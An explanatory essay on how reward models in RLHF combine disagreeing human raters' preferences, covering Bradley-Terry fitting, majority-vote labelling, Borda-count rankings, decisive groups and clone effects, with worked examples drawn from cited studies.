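# Whose preferences decide when reward models combine disagreeing raters

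## From ratings to a reward score, and what it means for a rater to decide

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their answers. Developers use it for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an answer is helpful or offensive. Raters, most of them paid workers, look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer uses these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score, and then trains the AI system to produce answers that score highly.

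A reward model combines many raters' judgments into a single score. When raters disagree, the fitting procedure determines how much each rater's judgments count, and it may not give them equal influence. A rater's effective weight is how much that rater moves the learned score, regardless of their share of the rating work. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe loss functions (the formulas that training minimizes) as implicit rules for combining preferences, which developers often adopt without asking whether they are good rules. Social choice theorists, who study mathematically how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, have asked that question about elections since the eighteenth century.

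### One prompt, two answers

Suppose a user asks when Malaysia became independent. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this question because it has two defensible answers. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Now suppose a developer shows both answers to 100 raters, and 60 prefer "1957".

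Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides what happens next into four steps: raters judge the answers, the developer combines the judgments where several people judged the same item, a reward model is fitted to the results, and reinforcement learning adjusts the AI system to score well on that model.

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an early Anthropic interface on which raters marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale. Before fitting the reward model, Anthropic reduced each mark to a plain choice of one answer over the other. Nearly everyone discards the strength of preference in this way, according to Lambert's *Lecture 8*. So a rater from Sabah who cares a great deal about 1963 and a rater who picked it without caring much leave identical records. Each record holds the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected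 answer, and in pooled training it omits the rater's name.

The developer could now keep only the majority's choice. Assume instead that all 100 records go into the fit. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out as follows:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

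Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that a rater prefers $y_1$. The reward model $r$ gives the first answer the score $r(x,y_1)$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%.

Fitting means choosing the reward model's adjustable numbers, written $\theta$, so that the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. That is the same as minimizing this loss:

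$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in\mathcal{D}} \log\left(1 + e^{-\left(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\right)}\right)$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of all comparisons, $y^+$ is the answer the rater preferred, and $y^-$ is the answer the rater rejected. A term is close to zero when the preferred answer scores far above the rejected one, and larger when the rejected answer scores higher.

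For the Malaysian question, write $d$ for the score of "1957" minus the score of "1963", and suppose the model is free to give this pair any scores it likes. The loss is then

$$60\log(1+e^{-d}) + 40\log(1+e^{d}),$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives $\sigma(d) = 0.6$, or $d = \ln(60/40) \approx 0.41$. The gap simply reproduces the vote share. (With more than two answers in play, the fitted scores rank them as a voting rule called the Borda count would.)

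Newer reward models often write out an assessment before giving a verdict, but they can still be trained with much the same logistic loss as earlier models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes one trained this way on pairwise preferences.

In the last step, the developer trains the AI system, whose behavior is a probability distribution $\pi$ over answers. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\right),$$

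where $\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]$ is the average score of the answers the system gives, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the system before this training, and KL is a measure of how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. The number $\beta$ sets how hard training pushes toward high scores. In the ideal case the solution is simple: training multiplies the odds of "1957" against "1963" by $e^{\beta d}$, which here is $1.5^{\beta}$.

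If the system initially gave both answers equally often, it ends up saying "1957" 60% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 88% at $\beta = 5$, and 98% at $\beta = 10$. At $\beta = 10$, users almost never see the answer that 40% of raters preferred. Halpern and colleagues make the general point that seemingly minor distortions in the reward model can become large ones in the trained system.

Developers still collect comparisons like these. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its paid workers, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses two public sets of human preference data in its RLHF stage. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that some developers skip the reward model where a program can check every answer. Lambert writes that it is unknown how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how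 much from other AI systems.

### Error, values and no opinion

Some of the forty raters who picked "1963" may have misread the question or hit the wrong button. They would choose differently if asked again, and with enough raters such errors average out. Others may believe that a country called Malaysia could not have become independent before it existed. They would give the same answer if asked again, and averaging outvotes them rather than correcting them.

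Another group, in between, has no view on a question but answers because the task demands it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that this happens often. Survey researchers have known this since the 1960s, when Philip Converse found that many respondents' answers to political questions bore little relation to their earlier answers. In the rating data Ghafouri and colleagues examined, removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Those raters may have had no opinion, but a rater who is truly torn will also waver, so inconsistency doesn't prove indifference.

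Pooled training can't distinguish these cases. In one hypothetical population of 100 raters, everybody is unsure, and each person would choose "1957" six times out of ten. In another, sixty people always choose "1957" and forty never do. If each person answers once, both populations will typically split about 60/40. The loss depends only on those counts, so the fitted gap is about 0.41 in both. That number fairly describes every rater in the first population but none in the second.

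Bradley-Terry fitting treats every 60/40 split as if it came from the unsure population, because the model contains only a single reward function and chance. It treats raters as interchangeable, as Halpern and colleagues put it, and their conflicting choices as noisy readings of one common truth. Asking each rater more questions would help. Under some structural assumptions, two comparisons per rater are enough in theory to recover the mix of opinions in the population, but only if there is a record of which comparisons came from the same person.

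It is hard to tell how much real disagreement between raters is about values. Chua and colleagues had 20 Malaysian participants judge answers to 107 prompts on locally contested topics. Three participants saw each prompt with three candidate answers and could accept any number of them. On 85 prompts (79%), two or more answers were each accepted by at least two of the three raters. Chua and colleagues conclude that keeping a single winner discards answers with majority support.

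The pattern appeared in 79% of prompts, but this is weaker evidence of plural values than it looks. Participants accepted 625 of 963 answers, about 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have shown the same pattern. The count alone therefore fits noise as well as it fits plural values, so the case for plural values depends on participants' written reasons. Some of those reasons give coherent local or practical grounds for an answer that lost.

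Even a developer who wants to respect disagreement has to decide which labels to count as errors. The method in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out logically inconsistent labels and models the rest as genuine disagreement. This disagreement is mild, since raters agree on which answer is better and differ over how good each one is, whereas the dispute over 1957 and 1963 is about which answer is better.

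Coyne argues that the choice depends on what raters are for. If they stand in for the developer, applying its standards to cases it has no time for, then dissent is just error and the developer may overrule it. If they supply evidence about a fact, the majority is a sensible guide to the truth, but if that fact is what a community thinks, the split among raters is part of the answer. Raters may also hold some authority themselves, like a small legislature. On that view, a minority has a legitimate claim on the outcome, and how to combine votes becomes a question of fairness. Coyne adds that raters can plausibly hold such authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer consents.

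### Decisive groups and dictators

In social choice theory, a group of voters is decisive over options $a$ and $b$ if the voting rule ranks $a$ above $b$ whenever all the group's members prefer $a$ to $b$, no matter how everyone else votes. The group is decisive outright if this holds for every pair of options. A dictator is a single voter who is decisive outright.

Under majority rule with 100 voters, any 51 people form a decisive group and nobody is a dictator. The same is true of the Malaysian question under pooled Bradley-Terry fitting if each rater supplies one comparison, so any 51 raters who agree determine which answer scores higher. Dissenting raters still reduce the gap between the two scores, and the size of that gap matters in the last step of training.

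These definitions come from elections, and *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) lists how RLHF differs from an election. Voters rank a short, fixed list of candidates, while raters see a small sample from an endless supply of prompts and answers. Different raters see different items, and the reward model must also score answers that nobody judged. Because all the scores depend on the same parameters, a group's ratings can affect the scores for prompts its members never saw.

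Sharing parameters can also take influence away from raters. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that it can violate unanimity, the property that all raters together are decisive. When the score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text, there are cases in which every rater prefers one answer but the fitted model scores the other higher. This happens because a single set of weights has to fit all the comparisons at once, and other comparisons have more influence on the fit. The proof uses a constructed worst case, so it doesn't show how often trained reward models do this. But it does mean that counting how many raters prefer each answer is not always enough to tell who decides.

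Strict dictators are unlikely in a system trained on many people's labels. The more useful notion is the near-dictator, a rater or group whose preference almost always prevails, whatever the others say. The last clause matters. A rater who gets their way on 95% of items because everyone shares their taste is not a near-dictator. One who gets their way on 95% of the items where everyone else objects is. (A rule that draws one rater by lottery for each item, a random dictatorship, has a dictator every time and perhaps no near-dictator overall.)

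### Three ways to measure weight

The easiest measure is label share, the fraction of the training comparisons that a rater supplied. Calculating it requires only a record of which rater supplied each comparison, but it doesn't show whether those comparisons changed the reward scores.

Pivotal probability comes closer to measuring who decides. A rater is pivotal on an item if changing their vote would change the outcome, which for a reward model can mean reversing the order of two scores. The probability depends on how the other raters vote. Under majority vote with three raters, if two vote by coin toss, the third is pivotal half the time. With 101 raters tossing coins, each is pivotal about 8% of the time. If the other hundred each have a 60% chance of choosing answer A over answer B, that drops to about 1%, although the rater's label share is the same.

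The removal effect asks how the learned reward would differ without a rater's labels. If $\mathcal{D}_i$ is the set of comparisons from rater $i$, and $d(\mathcal{D})$ is the score gap between two answers after fitting to the data $\mathcal{D}$, the effect on that gap is

$$\Delta_i = d(\mathcal{D}) - d(\mathcal{D}\setminus\mathcal{D}_i).$$

The same applies to groups. Any eight of the sixty raters who chose "1957" supplied 8% of the labels. They are not pivotal, since "1957" would still lead 52 to 48 if all eight switched sides. Yet removing them reduces the gap by about a third, from 0.41 to $\ln(52/40) \approx 0.26$.

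Refitting a large reward model once per rater takes a lot of compute. Influence functions estimate how training examples affect a fitted model without refitting it. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) applies them to reward models to find biased labels. Of 100 comparisons the method flagged, human checkers judged 47 mislabeled. Adding up the estimates over one rater's comparisons would give a rough estimate of the effect of removing that rater. The approximation is best for small changes, so it is least reliable for a rater who supplied a large part of the data, who is also the rater one would most want to check.

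The measures can give very different results even in a small case. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each judge the same ten pairs of answers, and the score for each answer can be set freely. All three agree on six pairs, but on the other four, Ana and Ben choose one answer and Carla chooses the other.

| Rater | Label share | On the winning side | Pivotal | Gap on the four split pairs without this rater (0.69 with all three) |
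|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1/3 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 |
| Ben | 1/3 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 |
| Carla | 1/3 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 | grows without limit |

Carla is on the winning side more often than not, but she decides nothing, because reversing any one of her votes would leave every pair in the same order. Her labels still affect the size of the reward gap. On the four split pairs, hers is the only dissenting vote, and it keeps the gap at $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Without it, the loss would keep falling as the gap widened, and only the practical limits of training would stop the gap from growing.

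Ana's perfect record is also misleading because it makes her look like a dictator. If Ben had sided with Carla on those four pairs, Ana would have lost all four. Ana and Ben are decisive together, but neither is decisive alone. Finding this out requires knowing the rule or rerunning it with different votes, because in these ten votes Ana never disagreed with both of the others at once.

Agreement figures for whole groups have the same weakness. A reward model might match men's preferences on 90% of items simply because men and women agree on most of them. Only the items where they disagree are relevant to who decides, and even for those we need to know what the model would have learned if the men had chosen differently.

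## Majority-vote labels: three raters, one recorded answer

In the Malaysian example, all 100 judgments went into the fit. Many developers instead show an item to several raters, keep the answer that most of them chose, and train on that answer alone. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) describes this as common practice for language data in general. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls it standard for reward models when several raters have judged the same comparison. The resulting majority-vote label is the same whether the vote was two to one or unanimous.

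### From 30% of the raters to 22% of the labels

Suppose 30% of the raters in a large pool always prefer shorter answers and the other 70% always prefer longer ones. For each comparison between a short and a long answer, the developer draws raters at random. With one rater per comparison, the short answer wins 30% of the time, so the minority's share of the labels equals its share of the pool.

With three raters, the short answer wins only if at least two of them belong to the group. The chance that all three do is $0.3^3 = 0.027$, and the chance that exactly two do is $3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 = 0.189$. Together that makes 21.6%. For an odd number of raters $n$ and a group that makes up a share $p$ of the pool, the group's share of the labels is

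$$M_n(p) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k},$$

where $k$ counts the group's members on the panel.

| Raters per comparison | Label share of a 30% group | Label share of a 10% group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 0.9% |
| 11 | 7.8% | 0.03% |

Smaller groups lose proportionally more when the developer moves from one rater per label to three. The 30% group's share of the labels falls by about a quarter, and the 10% group's falls by nearly three quarters. Both groups still do as much work. If the developer pays for 3,000 judgments, the 30% group supplies about 900 of them in either case. With one rater per label, those judgments determine 900 of 3,000 labels, but with three they determine about 216 of 1,000.

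Voting also widens the reward gap. If the reward model can score short and long answers freely, the gap in favor of long ones is $\ln(70/30) \approx 0.85$ with single raters and $\ln(78.4/21.6) \approx 1.29$ with panels of three. Reinforcement learning then amplifies the difference. At $\beta = 5$, an AI system that started out giving short and long answers equally often would give a short one about once in 70 answers with single raters and once in 630 with panels of three.

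Zhang and colleagues found that training on majority-vote labels made their reward models more decisive. They trained Bradley-Terry models on MultiPref, a public dataset with four raters per comparison, using either the majority-vote labels or every individual vote. On comparisons where no rater opposed the majority's choice, the models gave their favored answer an average probability of 0.79 after training on majority labels and 0.67 after training on all votes. On pairs that most raters had called a tie, the averages were 0.66 and 0.58.

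The binomial formula assumes that raters are drawn at random, and other ways of assigning them give very different results. Suppose the developer makes every panel of ten match the pool, with exactly three members of the group. If no other raters vote with the group, it loses every vote, so a perfectly representative panel is the worst arrangement for it under majority rule. If each panel instead comes entirely from one group, perhaps because a contractor sends whole batches to a single office, the group fills 30% of the panels and decides 30% of the labels.

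### The same formula as an argument for voting

Now suppose each comparison has a right answer and each rater picks it 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority of three is right with probability $M_3(0.7)$, or 78.4%. This rises to 83.7% with five raters and 92.2% with eleven. Each figure is 100% minus the corresponding figure for the 30% group. The calculation is the same whether the dissenting votes are errors or a minority's preferences, so majority voting reduces both equally.

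The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists two premises about the voters, competence (each is more likely to be right than wrong) and independence (one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely). Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, point to another assumption, that an objectively correct answer exists. This may well hold when raters judge a factual question about an AI answer, but it probably doesn't when they express a preference for short answers.

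Independence can fail even when there is a right answer. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI models judge how pairs of sentences relate logically, and counted a judgment as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people. To measure the overlap between the judges' errors, Kohli used the formula

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\phi},$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On one dataset it was 0.391, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. Independent voting would have made the panel about 94% accurate. Its actual accuracy was 72.0%, and the best single judge scored 71.8%. Weighting the votes by accuracy recovered little of the difference.

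In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges labeling preference pairs provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, even when all ten agreed. This result matters directly to developers who use AI judges in place of human raters, but it doesn't show how strongly human raters' errors are correlated. Still, people working from the same instructions could easily make the same mistakes.

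### When a vote can change the label

A rater on an odd-sized panel is pivotal when the others split evenly. If the others vote by coin toss, that happens half the time on a panel of three, as in the earlier example. On a panel of five, the other four can vote in 16 equally likely ways, six of which are two-two splits, so the fifth rater is pivotal 3/8 of the time.

In the example with short and long answers, two raters drawn from the pool split with probability $2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 42\%$. This is every rater's chance of being pivotal on a panel of three, whichever kind of answer they prefer. But the recorded answer matches a rater's preference only if at least one of the other two agrees, which happens 51% of the time for a rater who prefers short answers and 91% for one who prefers long answers. An audit that measured only pivotal probability would miss how much more often raters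 who prefer short answers are outvoted.

A rater is worse off when always grouped with the same two colleagues, if those two always agree with each other. The pair then has a majority on every item, so the third rater is never pivotal, as with Carla in the earlier example. If the pair agrees on only 90% of items, the third rater is pivotal on the other 10%.

A developer who keeps individual votes can look for such patterns. *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis, 2026) gives formulas for how much each member of a voting panel contributes to correct decisions, averaged over all the smaller panels one could form from it. The formulas were written for groups of AI classifiers, but they require only the votes and a correct answer for each item, and disputes about taste or values lack that correct answer.

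The tie-breaking rule also matters when raters vote on more than two answers. In the Malaysian data that Chua and colleagues collected, answers in position B received the most acceptances, 220 against 212 for A and 193 for C. Yet when they kept one winner per prompt, A won 57 prompts, B won 36 and C won 14. They describe the tie-breaking rule as arbitrary. Ties are frequent with only three votes per answer, and giving each tie to the first answer listed could produce this result.

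### Whose judgments lose

We can't tell from a single two-to-one vote whether the dissenter made a mistake, but raters' records over many items are better evidence. If dissent is mostly random error and raters are about equally careful, they should all match the majority label at similar rates. The same raters will be outvoted repeatedly if dissent comes from stable differences in judgment.

Prabhakaran and colleagues measured how well individual raters agreed with the majority labels on eight yes-or-no labeling tasks. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. When the task was to recognize disgust in a text, 27 of 82 raters had a kappa below 0.3. On a sentiment task, about a third of the 1,481 raters were also below 0.3. Some of these raters may have been careless, since carelessness also lowers agreement with the majority.

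On the sentiment task, the losses differed by race. White raters had an average kappa of 0.42 and Black raters 0.37, a statistically significant difference. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant. The racial gap is small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was about 0.26. So the majority labels fit some individuals much worse than others, and race accounts for little of that variation.

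*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines the kinds of items on which raters are outvoted. It uses HateXplain, a public dataset of 20,148 posts in which three crowdworkers labeled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. The three disagreed on 48.7% of the posts in the training set and on 950 posts in the test set. On 405 of those 950 test posts (42.6%), they disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or offensive.

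Muhumuza and colleagues interpret this as a sign that raters draw the line between offense and hatred in different places. Their main statistical test shows only that disagreement varies with the majority label. The rate is 67.9% for posts labeled offensive, 50.5% for those labeled hateful and 35.5% for those labeled normal. "Offensive" is the middle category, so raters can disagree with it in either direction, and one would expect more disagreement there even without deep differences in values.

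The words that raters highlighted to justify their labels are better evidence. Among pairs of raters who disagreed over whether a post was hateful or offensive, 58.2% highlighted words that overlapped by more than half. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. Those raters evidently noticed the same things in the post, so inattention is a poor explanation for their disagreement.

They also trained three classifiers that handled disagreement differently, and scored all three against the majority label. The first learned from majority labels. The second learned from vote proportions, so a two-to-one split counted as 67% and 33%. The third had a separate output for each of 106 raters and averaged the outputs to get a prediction.

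| Training method | Accuracy, unanimous posts | Accuracy, split posts | Average confidence when wrong on hateful/offensive splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Vote proportions | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| One output per rater, averaged | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

None of the methods closed the gap in accuracy. Accuracy was measured against the majority label, so this result doesn't show that they failed to learn minority views. The difference in confidence is more informative. The classifier trained on majority labels was most confident when it was wrong about disputed posts, as one would expect after training on labels that didn't record the disagreement. Averaging the separate outputs combines the raters again at the last step, as Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge, so minority views that the model has learned can still disappear from its predictions.

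The paper describes other limits. With three raters per post and no information about who they were, the study can't separate differences in values from personal quirks or noise. A two-to-one split may be one person's misreading. The study covers one dataset and one family of classifiers, and it didn't test reward models. It shows on which items voting discards the most judgments, but not whether any social group loses more judgments than others.

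*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses DICES-350, which includes the information about raters that HateXplain lacks. In this set of 350 chatbot conversations, the same 123 people judged whether each chatbot reply was safe. Under majority vote, a group of 61 or fewer can't decide the label of any item unless other raters agree with it.

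Oesterling and colleagues modeled how raters decide. An AI model first marked which features each conversation contained, such as the user asking for advice or the chatbot changing the subject. A fitting procedure then searched for combinations of features that predicted a verdict of "unsafe". They fitted separate rules to the majority vote within each demographic group and to the majority vote of all raters, then compared the rules.

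Most groups had their own rules that picked out conversations the group judged unsafe but the overall majority judged safe. A developer who trained on the majority labels would lose those objections. The rules also differed between groups. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot answered kindly before turning to Mount Everest. Millennial raters judged the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

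The same method also found clear mistakes. Some raters had called conversations unsafe because of what the user wrote, although their task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. A majority vote overrules these raters just as it overrules the Millennials who objected to the change of subject. A developer who can see the rules could clarify the instructions for the mistaken raters and consider the Millennials' objection.

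Oesterling and colleagues caution that their models show what groups disagree about, not why, and they don't claim that demographic identity causes the differences. The design's rules can only count toward "unsafe", so they can't represent a group's reasons for accepting a reply that the majority rejected. Each group's model also comes from a vote within the group, which overrides dissenting members before the groups are compared.

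They suggest adding each group's distinctive rules to the majority's. In social choice terms, this would make groups decisive in one direction only. A group could get replies covered by its rules marked unsafe against the majority's wishes, but no group could get a reply marked safe.

### What voting changes in training

OpenAI measured the benefit of voting in an early RLHF project on summaries of Reddit posts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reports that single raters agreed with the researchers 72% of the time on comparisons that several raters had judged. Taking the most common label from three raters raised agreement to 77%. Condorcet's formula predicts about 81% for three independent raters who are each right 72% of the time. Shared errors among the raters could explain the shortfall, but so could disagreement among the researchers, who agreed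 with one another only 73% of the time on a related set of comparisons.

The standard here was the researchers' judgment. In Coyne's terms, the raters stood in for the developer, so a vote improved the labels if it brought them closer to the developer's view. That improvement doesn't show whether the labels represented the raters better. Two raters agreed on 72% of comparisons on average, so a third rater would have decided the label on the other 28%.

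Even so, Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison, because they wanted as many labeled comparisons as possible. They also tried leaving out the workers who agreed least with others, and this did not help the reward model. Labels that raters had given with low confidence were less useful than confident ones, but including them was still better than dropping them. (Some developers keep every rater but weight the votes by estimated reliability.)

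A more recent experiment compared voting with the alternatives on the same data. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany use five-point scales to rate AI answers to prompts about gender, with about three raters per answer. They prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and trained seven AI models on each version, using a method that learns from preferences without a separate reward model. An AI judge then scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers.

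| Treatment of the ratings | Average fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| Keep one rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous items | 0.039 |

Majority voting did little better than using only one rater. Keeping every rating could have done better partly because it leaves more data, with 5,475 ratings for 1,761 answers. But averaging leaves only one label per answer, as voting does, and it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. That suggests voting discarded useful information about how raters differed. Keeping only unanimous items probably did poorly because raters disagreed on about 85% of the answers, which left little data. The experiment measured only toxicity, not whether raters had fair influence.

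These choices don't arise for many preference datasets, because only one rater judges each comparison. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes an experiment that kept one of MultiPref's four judgments per comparison, chosen at random, to imitate typical RLHF data collection. Most comparisons in one dataset used for *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) also had a single rater's judgment. Under this arrangement, the 30% of raters who prefer short answers still account for 30% of the labels. The developer combines their judgments with those of the other 70% only when fitting the reward model. With three or more answers, the fitted ranking can differ from the one produced by taking a majority vote on each comparison first.

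## Bradley-Terry fitting and the Borda count

When raters disagree about three or more answers, Bradley-Terry fitting can give the highest score to an answer that most of them like less than one of the others.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, under some assumptions, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda count, which is how often, on average, raters prefer an answer to each of the others. In an election under the Borda rule, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every rival that a voter places lower.

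### From the loss to the ranking

Take one prompt with $m$ answers. Write $p(a,b)$ for the share of comparisons between $a$ and $b$ that $a$ won, and $r_a$ for the score of $a$. If every pair appears equally often in the data, the loss is proportional to

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{a \neq b} p(a,b)\,\log \sigma(r_a - r_b).$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For answer $a$ this gives

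$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b).$$

The left side adds up the shares that the fitted scores predict for $a$, and the right side adds up the shares $a$ actually won. So the fit gets every answer's total right but may be wrong about individual pairs.

Call the actual total $W(a)$, and define $G(t) = \sum_b \sigma(t - r_b)$, where the sum now runs over all $m$ answers. Including $a$ itself adds $\sigma(0) = 1/2$, so the condition becomes

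$$G(r_a) = W(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

$G$ is the same increasing function of $t$ for every answer, so $r_a > r_b$ exactly when $W(a) > W(b)$. Dividing $W$ by a constant turns it into an average, so this order is the Borda ranking.

The argument needs four assumptions:

- The model can give each answer any score, whatever scores it gives the others.
- Every pair of answers appears equally often. Otherwise each answer has its own version of $G$, and a pair that appears very often pulls the scores toward its own result.
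- There are enough comparisons for the recorded shares to match the shares among the raters.
- The loss has a minimum. If one answer won every comparison, its score would rise forever. A small penalty on large scores prevents this, and the ranking result still holds.

The raters don't need to agree or choose the way the Bradley-Terry model describes. Siththaranjan and colleagues allow any hidden context to affect the judgments, including who the rater is.

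### Five raters and three colors

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which two raters rank three colors as red, green, blue, and three others rank them as blue, red, green. All five prefer red to green, while blue beats both red and green by three to two. Adding up the wins gives 7 for red, 6 for blue and 2 for green, so red gets the highest score.

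Yet three of the five raters put blue first. Blue is also a Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every other answer in a head-to-head majority vote. Solving the equations above puts red 0.31 points ahead of blue, and blue 1.24 points ahead of green.

| Pair | Share of raters who prefer the first color | Share that the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
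| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

No set of three scores can reproduce all three shares. The fit matches each color's total, which makes it predict the wrong majority preference between red and blue.

Two raters can outweigh three because of where they rank green. A rater who prefers $a$ to $b$ adds one point to $a$'s lead over $b$, plus one more for each answer ranked between them. The two red-first raters put green between red and blue, so each adds two points to red's lead, four in total. The three blue-first raters put nothing between blue and red, so each subtracts only one point, and red finishes one point ahead.

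Without green, each rater counts once, so blue wins three to two and scores 0.41 points higher than red. Suppose an AI system starts out giving each color equally often and is then trained with reinforcement learning using $\beta = 10$. It ends up answering "blue" 98% of the time if the raters never saw green, and "red" 95% of the time if they did. It almost never answers "green".

The size of a decisive group therefore depends on the number of answers. With the two answers in the Malaysian example, 51 of 100 raters were enough. With $m$ answers, a group can be sure of getting $a$ above $b$ only if it contains more than $(m-1)/m$ of the raters. For ten answers, that means 91 of 100. Eleven raters can outweigh the other 89 if the 11 rank all eight remaining answers between $a$ and $b$ and the 89 rank none there.

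Raters can exploit this by misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If two of the blue-first raters falsely ranked green above red, blue would win with 6 points to red's 5.

### Strong preferences count no more than weak ones

The Borda count depends on the order in which raters rank answers and doesn't reflect how strongly they prefer one to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' judgments. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer answers about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The reward model learns to give information about the grant a low score, which helps most users slightly but seriously harms the students who need it.

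They also trained a network on artificial data in which a hidden coin toss changed the value of some answers. The network's scores closely followed the Borda count rather than the answers' average value. One answer was worth 2 after heads and 0 after tails, for an average of 1, but it had the same Borda count as an answer always worth 0.45. If heads and tails stand for two kinds of rater, the fit ranks a modest benefit to everyone above a large benefit to half of them.

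This could also be a good thing, since a rule that gave more weight to stronger feelings would favor extreme raters. But a developer who would rather maximize average benefit can't do so reliably with a better formula, because Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons don't, in general, contain enough information to rank answers by their average value to raters.

### Whoever picks the answers helps to pick the winners

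Green changed the result although no rater liked it best. In practice, AI models usually write the answers that raters compare, and some of those answers are near-copies of each other. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) call these near-copies approximate clones and test whether they can change how a reward model ranks answers.

They used one prompt, "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions that focused on food, art or romance, and the same model also played three types of rater:

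| Share of raters | Likes most | Mildly interested in | Likes least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

Both datasets had 1,000 comparisons between descriptions, with the same mix of raters. The first covered these three topics, and the second added a fourth, restaurants, which is nearly the same as food. Procaccia and colleagues trained small neural networks on each dataset and averaged the results over 20 runs. Romance got the highest average reward on the first dataset and art on the second.

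The Borda count predicts this switch. Suppose 100 raters follow the table exactly and see no difference between food and restaurants, so each of those two gets half a point when they are compared.

| Topic | Points with three topics | Points with restaurants added |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | 110 | 150 |
| Art | 100 | 170 |
| Food | 90 | 140 |
| Restaurants | – | 140 |

Art gains most from the addition of restaurants because 70% of raters prefer art to food, and that preference now counts twice. Only 40% prefer romance to food. Art therefore replaces romance in first place, which favors the 30% who love art over the 40% who love romance, even though 70% of all raters still prefer romance to art. Whoever decided to include restaurants changed which raters got their way without changing anyone's preferences.

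The experiment also shows that the effect doesn't depend on raters seeing the same text many times, because each description appeared in only one comparison. The networks evidently treated similar descriptions alike, so the comparisons worked as if each topic were a single answer.

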